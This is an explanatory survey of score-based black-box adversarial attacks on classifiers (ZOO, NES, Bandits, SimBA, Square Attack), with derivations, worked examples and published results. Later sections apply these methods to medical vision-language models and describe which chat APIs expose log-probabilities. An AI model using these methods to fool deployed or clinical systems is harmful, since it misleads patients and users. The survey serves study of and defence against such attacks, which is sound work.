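# Score-based and reinforcement-learning black-box adversarial attacks, and their use on text, clinical codes and other discrete inputs

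## What does an attacker see and control when only a model's scores are available?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) describe an image network that correctly recognises a tiger cat but classifies it as a bus after a slight, specific change to the pixels. People often can't see any difference between the two pictures. The idea is older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, dates the earliest known instances to 1988, mentions attacks on spam filters from 2004, and credits two groups with independently finding an effective way to fool neural networks in 2013.

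Those 2013 methods needed access to the inside of the model, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. The attacker submits inputs to the model under attack, called the target model (or "victim model" in many papers), and works from the replies. One submission and its reply make a query. If the replies contain numbers, such as a probability for each class, the attack is score-based. Some attackers use the scores to estimate which way to change the input, some search at random and keep the changes that help, and some use reinforcement learning, where a program tries changes and learns from the rewards they earn. Researchers developed most of this work on images, whose pixels can shift by tiny amounts, unlike sentences or lists of diagnosis codes.

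### Four levels of access

At one extreme, called the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters. This makes an attack much easier because the attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows which way to move each number in the input and how strongly the move would increase the model's error. Few outsiders have this access to a commercial system, but according to NIST, people study the setting because it tests a model against the worst case.

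The attacker sees only the model's scores, which papers also call soft labels or confidences. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, separates interfaces that return a score for every class from those that return scores only for the k most likely classes (top-k access). With top-k access, an attacker who wants to raise the score of an unlikely class gets no feedback until that class enters the top k.

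With less access than this, the attacker sees only the predicted label, and the attack is called decision-based or "hard-label". For example, a face-recognition tool might return only "match" or "no match".

Finally, the attacker may get no replies at all. Suya and colleagues describe someone who writes malware to evade a victim's detector but cannot test it on that detector first. This attacker has to rely on transfer, which means using white-box methods to build adversarial examples against a surrogate model, one whose parameters are available, and sending them to the target in the hope that they work there too. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the strict version of this setting, in which the attacker makes no queries to the target while preparing the example.

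According to NIST's summary of the research, transfer works because different models learn decision boundaries (the borders where the predicted label flips) that partly coincide. An input that crosses one model's boundary therefore has a fair chance of crossing another's, though how fair depends on the models. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 59 black-box attacks on common image models. Its best result came from two transfer methods used together, which had an average success rate of 78.5% across the target models. Building a surrogate also takes computation, which *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) lists as a drawback when the target was trained on a collection as large as ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in a thousand categories.

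An attacker can combine these levels of access by using a surrogate to choose which changes to test on the target. Zheng and colleagues found that the strongest score-based attacks in their comparison, which date from 2022 onwards, did this. A result for a "score-based attack" may therefore assume that the attacker has only scores or also has a good surrogate, which is a considerable advantage.

### Writing the attack as a minimisation

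What the attacker controls is the input, within limits. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, which became a standard score-based method, set the problem up in the usual way. An image x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. The model f returns a score f_k(x) for each class k and predicts the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves

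$$\min_{x'} \; L(x',y) = f_y(x') - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon,\; x' \in [0,1]^d .$$

The margin loss L is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The model is right while L is positive, and the attack succeeds once L drops below zero, because another class then scores higher than the correct one.

The constraint is the perturbation budget, ε. With the ℓ∞ norm, the budget caps the change to any single number. Andriushchenko and colleagues used ε = 0.05 on ImageNet, which lets each colour value move by at most 5% of its range. With the ℓ2 norm, the budget caps the straight-line distance between the two images, which allows a large change in a few places if the rest stays nearly the same. With this norm, they used ε = 5. The last part, x′ ∈ [0,1]^d, requires the result to be a valid image.

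Rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion also restrict how many queries an attacker can make. Suya and colleagues mention one exception, a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, where queries are unlimited but the parameters stay hidden. Academic comparisons commonly allow 10,000 queries per image.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) reduces the standard attack to a short loop. The attacker generates a candidate within the budget, queries the model with it and computes its margin. If the margin is lower than the best so far, the attacker keeps the candidate, and otherwise discards it. The loop stops when the margin goes negative or the queries run out. Researchers have put nearly all their ingenuity into generating the candidates, and some generators use several queries for each one.

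Sometimes any error will do (an untargeted attack). Sometimes the attacker wants one particular wrong answer t (a targeted attack), and then the quantity to push down becomes

$$\max_{j\neq t} f_j(x') - f_t(x'),$$

the gap between the chosen class and its best rival. This is harder, since the chosen class has to beat every other class, including wrong ones that happen to be closer.

### An example with three classes

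Suppose a model sorts pictures into cat, dog and fox, and the picture shows a cat. The attacker tries changes A and B separately, then adds change C to A. The numbers here are invented.

| Input | Cat | Dog | Fox | Predicted label | Margin for any error | Margin for "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 | cat | 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32 | 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54 |
| Change A | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 | cat | 0.50 − 0.41 = 0.09 | 0.50 − 0.09 = 0.41 |
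| Change B | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 | cat | 0.70 − 0.22 = 0.48 | 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62 |
| A and C | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.09 | dog | 0.44 − 0.47 = −0.03 | 0.47 − 0.09 = 0.38 |

From the scores on the first three queries, an attacker can see that change A closed most of the gap and change B widened it, so the sensible move is to keep A and build on it. One more change makes the model err. If the attacker wanted the model to answer "fox", though, more work remains, because fox still trails by 0.38.

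A label-only attacker who sends the same first three inputs receives "cat" each time, and so cannot tell the change that nearly worked from the one that backfired. If the interface returned only the top score, the attacker would see it fall from 0.62 to 0.50 but would not see that the score for "dog" had risen to 0.41.

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) make the same point geometrically in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*. The margin computed from scores, plotted over all possible inputs, is a continuous surface whose slopes an attacker can follow. If the margin is computed from labels alone, it is a step function, flat nearly everywhere with a sudden drop at the boundary, so small trial changes on the flat parts reveal nothing.

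To get around this, the label-only Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts with an image the model already gets wrong, which can be random noise, and moves it towards the original while checking at every step that the label stays wrong. Cheng and colleagues instead choose a direction away from the original and use a binary search on the labels to measure the distance to the boundary in that direction. That distance usually varies smoothly, so it can replace the missing margin.

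Label-only attacks needed many queries in 2018. Cheng and colleagues reported that, against ResNet-50, a common ImageNet model, the Boundary Attack took 123,407 queries to get within an average ℓ2 distance of 5.98, and their own method took 127,086 to reach 4.71. Square Attack, which uses scores, needed an average of 616 queries against a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5. The figures are not directly comparable, because the label-only attacks tried to make the change as small as possible, while the score-based attack stopped at its first success within the budget. Still, the gap is around two hundredfold. It has probably narrowed since then, as NIST describes fewer than 1,000 queries as typical for recent black-box techniques, though it doesn't separate score-based attacks from label-only ones.

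More information helps an attacker only if they have a method that uses it. Of the attacks Suya and colleagues surveyed, only one was designed for top-k scores. They adapted Square Attack to this setting and tested it on targeted attacks, with only the top class's score visible and a limit of 100,000 queries. The adapted attack clearly beat the earlier top-k method, but a label-only attack, which ignored the score, mostly beat both.

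### Success rates and query counts

Papers usually report the attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes an error) and the mean and median number of queries.

An attack's success rate depends on which inputs are counted, so papers that choose differently will report different rates for the same attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images and computed their query statistics only on those the model classified correctly before the attack. That is sensible, since an image the model already gets wrong would count as a success without any attack.

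The mean and median number of queries can differ widely because a few hard images take most of the queries. Against VGG-16-BN, another image model, Square Attack under the ℓ∞ budget averaged 31 queries with a median of 1. For at least half of the images it attacked successfully, the initial guess, a pattern of random vertical stripes, was enough.

A more serious problem is that query averages normally cover only successful attacks. If an attack fails on every difficult image, the queries it used on those images are left out of its average. Andriushchenko and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared Square Attack with SimBA-DCT, which tests small steps along a fixed set of directions. Both attacks targeted Inception v3 under the ℓ2 budget, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The last column is calculated from their figures and counts every failure as the full 10,000 queries.

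| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries, images all attacks solved | Mean queries, failures charged at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 647 | about 3,970 |
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 | about 1,730 |

On the images that Square Attack, SimBA-DCT and a third attack all solved, Square Attack needed on average little more than half as many queries as SimBA-DCT. By the usual average, which counts every image an attack solved, SimBA-DCT appears to need 40% fewer queries than Square Attack. This is because SimBA-DCT failed on more than a third of the images, while Square Attack's average includes many hard images that SimBA-DCT never solved. The median is less misleading (564 queries for SimBA-DCT against 385 for Square Attack), but it also understates the difference. On the shared images, the medians are 552 and 181.

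A mean query count is therefore nearly meaningless without a failure rate. Either of the last two columns would be a fairer single number. Counting each failed attack as if it had used the full query limit avoids the need to rerun a rival's attack, but the result depends on the limit.

Suya and colleagues also criticize some papers for claiming that a new attack beats older ones when the older ones were designed for an attacker with less access. Given the same access, the older attack sometimes wins. When they added surrogate models to one such baseline, the original paper's claim no longer held.

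### Which deployed systems return scores?

In 2017, Brendel and colleagues wrote that real applications rarely expose scores. This was their main argument for label-only attacks, and they demonstrated theirs on two models from the image-recognition company Clarifai. By 2023, Suya and colleagues thought an attacker facing a deployed classifier would most likely see top-k scores. Their examples included Clarifai, whose models by then returned scores for up to 200 classes, and Google's Cloud Vision service, which chooses among tens of thousands of labels, so there is little reason for it to return a score for every one.

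Chat models return text by default. Some can also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. If a developer sets up the model to classify messages as "spam" or "genuine", the log-probability of the word it answers with works as a class score, and a list of the most likely alternatives amounts to top-k access.

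Whether an attacker can get log-probabilities seems to depend on the model and even on its settings. On OpenAI's developer forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* includes a working request for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported in January 2026 that both models returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but returned an empty list if the request also required a fixed reply format. With reasoning on, such requests are apparently refused. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread active until March 2026, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". On Google's forum, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* describes an error when a user requested log-probabilities from Gemini through its OpenAI-compatible interface. A reply confirmed that this interface did not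 support them yet, but the thread does not establish what Gemini's own interface returns. These are users' reports, not company documentation, and providers can change such settings at any time.

Attackers outside the laboratory may not use scores at all. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

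## How can a gradient be estimated from scores?

A white-box attacker computes the gradient of the margin, moves every input value a little in the direction that lowers the margin, and repeats. A black-box attacker can do the same with a gradient estimated from queries. This is zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only a function's values, not its derivatives. Estimating the gradient takes nearly all the queries, so researchers have mostly tried to find a usable direction with fewer of them.

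### One input value at a time

The simplest method is to nudge a single value up, then down, and compare the results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this idea. Let f be the function the attacker wants to lower, e_i the vector with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and h a small step. The slope at position i is then roughly

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}.$$

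A one-sided version compares f(x + he_i) with f(x) and needs about half as many queries, because all positions can share the query at x. The two-sided version is more accurate because the curvature of f changes both scores equally and cancels in the subtraction, leaving an error proportional to h² instead of h. A smaller h reduces this error in theory, but scores have a limited number of digits, and if h is too small both queries return the same number. Chen and colleagues used h = 0.0001.

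Estimating the gradient one input value at a time needs many queries when the input is large. Inception v3 takes images of 299×299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values. At two queries per value, one full gradient requires 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of steps.

ZOO reduces the number of queries per iteration by estimating only part of the gradient. In each iteration, the attacker picks 128 positions at random, uses 256 queries to estimate the slopes there, and changes only those values. The attacker also works with the logarithms of the scores. A confident classifier may give the correct class 0.97 and the other classes almost nothing, and logarithms make small increases in those low scores easier to measure. The difference between the logarithms changes sign exactly where the ordinary margin does.

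Chen and colleagues also reduced the number of values to optimise from 268,203 to 3,072. They optimised a coarse 32×32×3 pattern of changes and enlarged it to the size of the image by interpolation. If progress stalled, they moved to a 64×64 grid and then a 128×128 one, concentrating on regions where the earlier pattern had changed the pixels most.

With only the coarse grid, ZOO fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs that the model had classified correctly. Each attack could make up to 192,000 slope estimates, or about 384,000 queries, which is fewer than estimating one full gradient would take. The changes were about three times as large in ℓ2 distance as those of a white-box attack.

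The ZOO paper reports a targeted attack on Inception v3 for a single photograph, a bagel chosen because the untargeted attack had failed on it. ZOO got the model to classify it as a grand piano after 15,227 iterations, or roughly 3.9 million queries. The attack failed without the gradual move from coarse to fine grids. One deliberately hard image is weak evidence of the average query count, but it shows that this kind of attack could take millions of queries in 2017.

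ZOO's main attraction was that it needed no surrogate model. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, it succeeded in 100% of untargeted and 96.8% of targeted attacks, compared with 76.1% and 11.5% for the better of two surrogate-based attacks. However, the surrogate's training started from only 150 images, so this comparison probably overstates ZOO's advantage.

### The log-derivative identity

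An attacker can also change all the values at once, at random, and use the scores to work out which changes helped. An identity from probability theory justifies this without requiring any derivative of the model.

Let p_φ(z) be a probability distribution over candidate inputs z, with parameters φ that the attacker can adjust. Let F(z) be a number computed from the model's scores on z, such as the margin. The average of F over the candidates is

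$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}[F(z)]=\int F(z)\,p_\phi(z)\,dz .$$

The attacker wants to know how to adjust φ so that this average falls. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi J=\int F(z)\,\nabla_\phi p_\phi(z)\,dz=\int F(z)\,p_\phi(z)\,\frac{\nabla_\phi p_\phi(z)}{p_\phi(z)}\,dz=\mathbb{E}\big[F(z)\,\nabla_\phi\log p_\phi(z)\big].$$

The first step moves the derivative inside the integral, which is valid for the smooth distributions that attackers use. F(z) does not depend on φ, so only p_φ needs to be differentiated. The second step multiplies and divides by p_φ, and the third uses the rule that the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p.

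Because the result is an average, the attacker can estimate it by sampling. They draw candidates from p_φ, query the model with each one, and average the vectors ∇ log p_φ(z), weighted by F(z). They can compute these vectors exactly because they chose p_φ. They need only the number F(z) from the model, so F can have jumps or flat parts. The candidates can also be discrete, with a sum replacing the integral. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm in reinforcement learning, uses the same identity.

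Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used the identity to attack image models. They took an existing optimisation method, natural evolution strategies (NES), and drew candidates from a Gaussian cloud around the current image. A candidate is z = x + σu, where u is a list of d independent standard normal numbers, σ sets the width of the cloud, and the adjustable parameter φ is the centre x. The logarithm of the Gaussian density is −‖z − x‖²/2σ² plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to x is (z − x)/σ², which equals u/σ, so the identity becomes

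$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[F(x+\sigma u)]=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[F(x+\sigma u)\,u].$$

Strictly, this is the gradient of F averaged over the cloud. When σ is small it is close to the gradient of F itself.

Sampling this formula directly would give a terribly noisy estimate. Suppose the margin is about 0.6 everywhere near x and σ is 0.001. Every sample then contributes about 600u, whichever way u points, and these contributions cancel only over a huge number of samples. The useful information is in the small differences between margins. To isolate it, Ilyas and colleagues paired each u with its opposite:

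$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

The shared 0.6 now cancels in every pair, but the estimate takes 2n queries. Another variant subtracts F(x) instead, so all samples can share one baseline query. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes this variant as widely used.

Each bracket, divided by 2σ, is a two-sided finite difference along a random direction instead of along one pixel value. The attacker measures the slope in n random directions and estimates the gradient by adding the directions in proportion to their slopes. The attacker then moves every pixel value by a small fixed step according to the sign of the estimate, trims the result to fit the perturbation budget, and repeats the process.

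Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is closely related to NES, but each entry of u is usually +1 or −1 with equal probability, rather than a normal random number. Guan, Jin and Wang use SPSA in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* to find image changes that make models that read both images and text produce harmful answers.

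### One estimate worked by hand

Take a model with three inputs and two classes. It gives the correct class the score

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2x_1-x_2+0.5x_3)}},$$

and the other class 1 − p(x), so the margin is F(x) = 2p(x) − 1. At x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) the exponent's bracket is 0.7 and the margin is 0.336. The attacker can see the margin but not the formula. They choose σ = 0.1 and draw two random directions, u₁ = (0.5, 1.2, −0.4) and u₂ = (1.1, −0.3, 0.8).

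| Query | Input sent to the model | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| x + 0.1u₁ | (0.55, 0.62, 0.36) | 0.3185 |
| x − 0.1u₁ | (0.45, 0.38, 0.44) | 0.3540 |
| x + 0.1u₂ | (0.61, 0.47, 0.48) | 0.4582 |
| x − 0.1u₂ | (0.39, 0.53, 0.32) | 0.2022 |

Along u₁ the slope is (0.3185 − 0.3540)/0.2, or about −0.18, and along u₂ it is (0.4582 − 0.2022)/0.2 = 1.28. Multiplying each direction by its slope gives roughly (−0.09, −0.21, 0.07) and (1.41, −0.38, 1.02). Their average is the estimate:

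$$\hat g\approx(0.66,\,-0.30,\,0.55).$$

The true gradient, which a white-box attacker would calculate from the formula, is about (0.89, −0.44, 0.22). The estimate's third entry is much too large, but all three signs are right. If the attacker moves each input by 0.25 in the direction opposite to the sign of its estimated gradient entry, the new input is (0.25, 0.75, 0.15), the margin is −0.087, and the model gets it wrong.

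One pair would not have been enough, because the estimate from u₁ alone has the wrong sign in its first entry. That entry affects the model's output most, so a step based on those signs would have raised the margin.

### Why the error grows with the number of inputs

When σ is small, each pair contributes approximately (u·g)u, where g is the true gradient. On average this equals g, so the estimate is right in the long run. But u has a component of ordinary size in every one of the d dimensions, and only one dimension lies along g. The rest is noise. For Gaussian directions the expected squared error after n pairs works out at

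$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2\approx\frac{d+1}{n}\,\|g\|^2 .$$

With three inputs and two pairs, the expected squared error is twice the squared length of the gradient, so the estimate in the example above was more accurate than average. With 268,203 inputs and 50 pairs, the expected squared error is more than 5,000 times the squared length, and the typical error is 73 times as long as the gradient. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient would be around 0.014, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. Measuring 50 pixel values one at a time does no better on average, because it leaves all the others unknown.

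An attack can succeed on many images even with a rough gradient estimate. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, gave a one-step attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and chose the other signs at random. The attack still caused more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images to be misclassified at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. About half of the random signs are right by chance, so their effects roughly cancel, and the 20% known to be correct still push the margin down.

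An NES estimate from 50 pairs captures much less than that in any one step. But the true gradient stays fairly similar between steps while the noise changes, so over many steps the noise partly cancels and the small correct component accumulates.

Qin and colleagues derived an upper bound on the expected number of queries for functions that have a limit on how fast they change but no other helpful structure. The bound grows with d³, where d is the number of inputs. For Inception v3, d³ alone is about 2 × 10¹⁶. Real attacks need thousands of queries, so the bound is no use for predicting how many queries an attack will need.

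The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the width σ. When Qin and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.05, the failure rate of NES on ImageNet rose from 5.1% to 22.8%, because comparing points farther apart gives a less accurate estimate of the local slope. The attacker therefore needs close points, but if a defender adds random noise to each query, the noise can easily hide the differences between their scores.

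Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on Inception v3 with 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of a million queries, it succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries. They reported that it needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than methods like ZOO. Part of that gap is probably because ZOO tries to make the change as small as possible, which is a harder task.

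At the time, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after a free allowance. At that rate, 11,550 queries cost about $28, while the 3.9 million queries for ZOO's bagel example would have cost over $9,000.

NES can also work when the model returns only its top class and that class's score, but the attacker has to start with a picture of the target class so that its score is visible from the first query. Ilyas and colleagues started this way, then alternated between blending in the original image and using NES to keep the target class on top. This succeeded on 93.6% of images, but the median number of queries rose to 49,624. They also used the approach for a targeted attack on Google's Cloud Vision service.

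### What an attacker can know about the gradient in advance

By mid-2018, it seemed that random sampling might have reached its limit. Measuring n slopes gives n equations for d unknowns, and when n is much smaller than d, infinitely many gradients fit them. The least-squares solution is the shortest of these. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES gives almost the same solution, and that no estimator of the usual kind can do better if the gradient could be any vector.

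But the gradient of an image classifier can't be just any vector, and attacks could use its regularities to save more queries. These gradients do not appear to be sparse, meaning mostly zeros, so instead of signal-processing methods that exploit sparsity, Ilyas and colleagues used two other regularities.

The gradient changes slowly during an attack. Gradients at successive steps of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so an attacker who estimates each gradient from scratch uses queries to recover much the same information every time.

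Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients. When Ilyas and colleagues averaged the gradient over square tiles, the result pointed in a fairly similar direction to the original gradient. Treating each k×k tile as one value reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of k².

Their attack, Bandits, takes its name from bandit optimisation, in which a player learns the loss only for the action they took. The attacker keeps a running guess v of the direction that lowers the margin. In each round they draw a random vector u and form two variations on the guess, q₁ = v + δu and q₂ = v − δu. They query the model at x + cq₁ and x + cq₂, where c is a small probing step, and update the guess. For the ℓ2 budget, with F as the margin, the update is

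$$v\leftarrow v+\eta\,\frac{F(x+cq_2)-F(x+cq_1)}{c\,\delta}\,u .$$

If q₁ lowers the margin more than q₂, the fraction is positive and v moves towards u; otherwise, v moves away from u. The attacker then shifts the image a little along v and keeps v for the next round. Each round needs only two queries because v carries over information from earlier rounds. To use the similarity between pixels, the attacker stores v at the lower resolution of the tiles and enlarges it before each query.

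The table below compares untargeted attacks on Inception v3, using 10,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The averages in the two query columns include only the images that were successfully attacked with NES.

| Attack | Failure rate, ℓ∞ | Mean queries, ℓ∞ | Failure rate, ℓ2 | Mean queries, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, earlier gradients only | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
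| Bandits, earlier gradients and tiles | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

With both kinds of prior knowledge, Bandits needed a third to two-fifths as many queries as NES and failed much less often. The paper's text gives a fivefold saving for ℓ2, but its table supports only a threefold one. Reusing gradients helped most with the failure rate under ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, the tiles accounted for most of the improvement, and they work because adjacent values in an image tend to behave alike.

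ZOO's coarse grid and the Bandits tiles are both forms of dimension reduction. In general, the attacker writes the changed image as x + D(y), where y is a short list of m numbers and D turns it into a full-sized pattern. The attacker estimates the gradient only with respect to y, so the sampling error depends on m instead of d. For a 32×32×3 grid, m is 87 times smaller than d, so the attacker needs about 87 times fewer pairs for the same relative error. D can also build the pattern from a few smooth, low-frequency waves.

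The patterns that D can produce may not include a successful change. This happened with the bagel, for which ZOO found no adversarial example on the 32×32 grid. Chen and colleagues started with a small m and raised it when progress stopped, which is a sensible compromise.

### Directions from a surrogate model

An attacker with a surrogate model can use its gradient as a first guess at the target's. They calculate this gradient exactly, without querying the target, then use two queries to measure the target's slope along it. If the two models' gradients have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, the error formula above implies that an attacker using random directions would need about 2,700 pairs, or 5,400 queries, to find an equally good direction on Inception v3. The two queries also provide a check that a pure transfer attack lacks. If the surrogate is misleading, the measured slope will be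 close to zero, and the attacker can go back to random directions having wasted only those two queries.

There is strong evidence that surrogate models help, although ZOO's original selling point was that it did not need one. In the BlackboxBench comparison by Zheng and colleagues, first posted in December 2023, MCG came first overall and PRGF was close behind, and both use surrogates to guide their queries. SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient, did best among the methods that estimated gradients without a surrogate. Square Attack led the random-search methods, which estimate no gradient. Zheng and colleagues found that most methods before 2022 improved either the success rate or the number of queries but worsened the other, while MCG and PRGF improved both and kept a high success rate under very small perturbation budgets.

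The original query counts are a poor guide to other targets. For most attacks in the benchmark, two newer image models, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, took more queries relative to the success rate than the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception v3, the model used for most of the figures above, was sometimes as hard to attack as the newer two, including with Bandits. Images also differ greatly in how hard they are to attack. On those far from the model's decision boundary, every method either needed many queries or failed.

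### Medical models that read images

Estimating gradients from scores still works on recent models. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (ICML 2026) applies the method to models that answer medical questions about images. The targets were MedGemma 4B and 27B, two medical models from Google, and Qwen3-VL-Instruct 4B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. The attacks used multiple-choice questions from the medical benchmark MedXpertQA.

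The attacker could see the next-token scores and so could treat the answer letters as classes. The attack changed only the image, within a fixed budget, and used a low-frequency prior to narrow the search.

The attack changed the models' answers on more than 40% of the questions they had first answered correctly. The images included radiology, pathology and electrocardiograms. The attack consistently worked better on colour images than when it could alter only brightness, which leaves fewer values to adjust.

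A rate of 40% is well below what NES and ZOO achieved on Inception v3, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. It is still high for a medical system. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* concludes that keeping a model's parameters secret is not enough to protect it, and recommends monitoring the scores a system exposes. That conclusion applies to clinical products that return next-token scores. If a product returns only its written answer, an attacker would need a label-only method or a surrogate.

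## How do attacks search without estimating a gradient?

In a direct search, the attacker changes the input, queries the model, and keeps the change if the margin falls or undoes it otherwise. Every query therefore tests a change that the attacker might keep, whereas a gradient-estimation attack such as NES uses most of its queries only to measure slopes.

Direct search also works where local gradients are misleading. Some defences leave the scores almost flat close to each image, which is called gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that masking does not affect Square Attack because it never uses local gradients. Most random changes are useless, however, so a search attack's success depends on which changes it proposes.

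### Small steps in fixed directions

SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack), which Guo and colleagues published in 2019, is about as simple as such an attack can be. The attacker first chooses a set of directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. In the simplest set, each direction changes a single pixel value. The attacker then repeats four steps, where δ is the total change so far and α is a fixed step size:

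1. Pick a direction q at random from those not yet used.
2. Query the model with x + δ + αq.
3. If the correct class's score falls, add αq to δ and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, query x + δ − αq and keep that change if it lowers the score. If neither sign helps, leave δ alone.

The score is usually almost linear over such a short step, so if one sign raises it, the other lowers it. The first guess is right about half the time, so each direction takes about 1.5 queries on average.

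Because the steps are at right angles, no step undoes an earlier one, and by Pythagoras the ℓ2 length of the change after k accepted steps is α√k. With α = 0.2 and an ℓ2 budget of 5, the attacker uses up the budget after 625 accepted steps, or about 940 queries, and can't benefit from the rest of a 10,000-query limit. This may partly explain why SimBA-DCT failed so often in the earlier comparison with Square Attack.

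SimBA-DCT searches along smooth waves that span the whole image instead of along single pixel values. Each wave shifts many neighbouring values in the same direction, and because neighbouring values tend to have similar gradients, their effects add up.

### Squares at the edge of the budget

SimBA moves gradually away from the original image. Square Attack starts at the edge of the perturbation budget and stays there. To see why, suppose that the margin is roughly linear within an ℓ∞ budget, with slope g_i for input value i:

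$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i,\qquad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon .$$

The sum is lowest when δ_i is −ε wherever the slope is positive and +ε wherever it is negative. The attacker should therefore change every value by the full ε, and only has to find the direction of each change.

The attacker begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each of the three colours, they choose +ε or −ε at random and add it to the original image. If the model still gets the image right, they repeat the following:

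1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random, and set every pixel in the square to its original value plus that amount. Trim any value outside the valid range.
3. Query the model once. Keep the new square if the margin falls, and restore the previous pattern if it doesn't.

A new square replaces whatever was there before, so the attacker can keep correcting earlier choices without exceeding the budget. With SimBA, each accepted step permanently uses up some of the ℓ2 budget.

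The attacker shrinks the squares on a schedule. If the first squares cover 5% of a 299×299 image, they are 67 pixels wide. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attacker halves the area after 10, 50 and 200 queries, leaving squares 24 pixels wide, and then keeps halving the area at longer intervals. A large square has a good chance of improving the pattern early on, when it is mostly random. Later, much of the pattern is already useful, and a large square would probably do more harm than good.

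An ℓ2 budget limits the total change, so the attacker can't move every value by the maximum. To strengthen the change in one square, they have to weaken it in another.

### Choosing plus or minus for each block

If an attack changes every pixel value in an image by either +ε or −ε, it has finitely many patterns of signs to choose from. In their 2019 "parsimonious" attack, Moon, An and Song divided the image into blocks, gave every pixel in a block the same sign, and searched over the signs.

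In this example, an image has four blocks, A to D, all starting at −ε. The attacker first switches blocks to +ε one at a time, always choosing the switch that lowers the margin most. When no further switch lowers the margin, they try switching blocks back to −ε. The margins below are invented.

| Stage | Blocks at +ε, with the resulting margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none: 0.18 | – |
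| First switch | A: 0.06; B: 0.08; C: 0.09; D: 0.23 | switch A |
| Second switch | A, B: 0.02; A, C: 0.05; A, D: 0.11 | switch B |
| Third switch | A, B, C: 0.01; A, B, D: 0.07 | switch C |
| Fourth switch | A, B, C, D: 0.06 | leave D |
| Switching back | B, C: −0.01 | success |

Block A is the best one to switch at first, but once B and C have changed, leaving A switched weakens the attack. An attacker who only added switches would have stopped at a margin of 0.01, with the model still correct.

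This search takes 12 queries, and testing all 16 patterns would take only slightly more. But a 32×32 grid with three colours has 3,072 blocks and about 10^925 patterns. Choosing just the first switch this way would take 3,072 queries.

Moon and colleagues reduced the number of queries in two ways. They began with large blocks and later split them, so that each smaller block started with the larger block's sign and the attacker only had to correct the exceptions. They also recorded how much each switch had helped when last tested, and retested the most promising ones first. In the example, switching D made matters worse at the start, so the attacker never needs to test it again, and the search takes 9 queries instead of 12. This shortcut is safe if a switch never becomes more helpful as other blocks change, a property called submodularity. Image models satisfy it only approximately.

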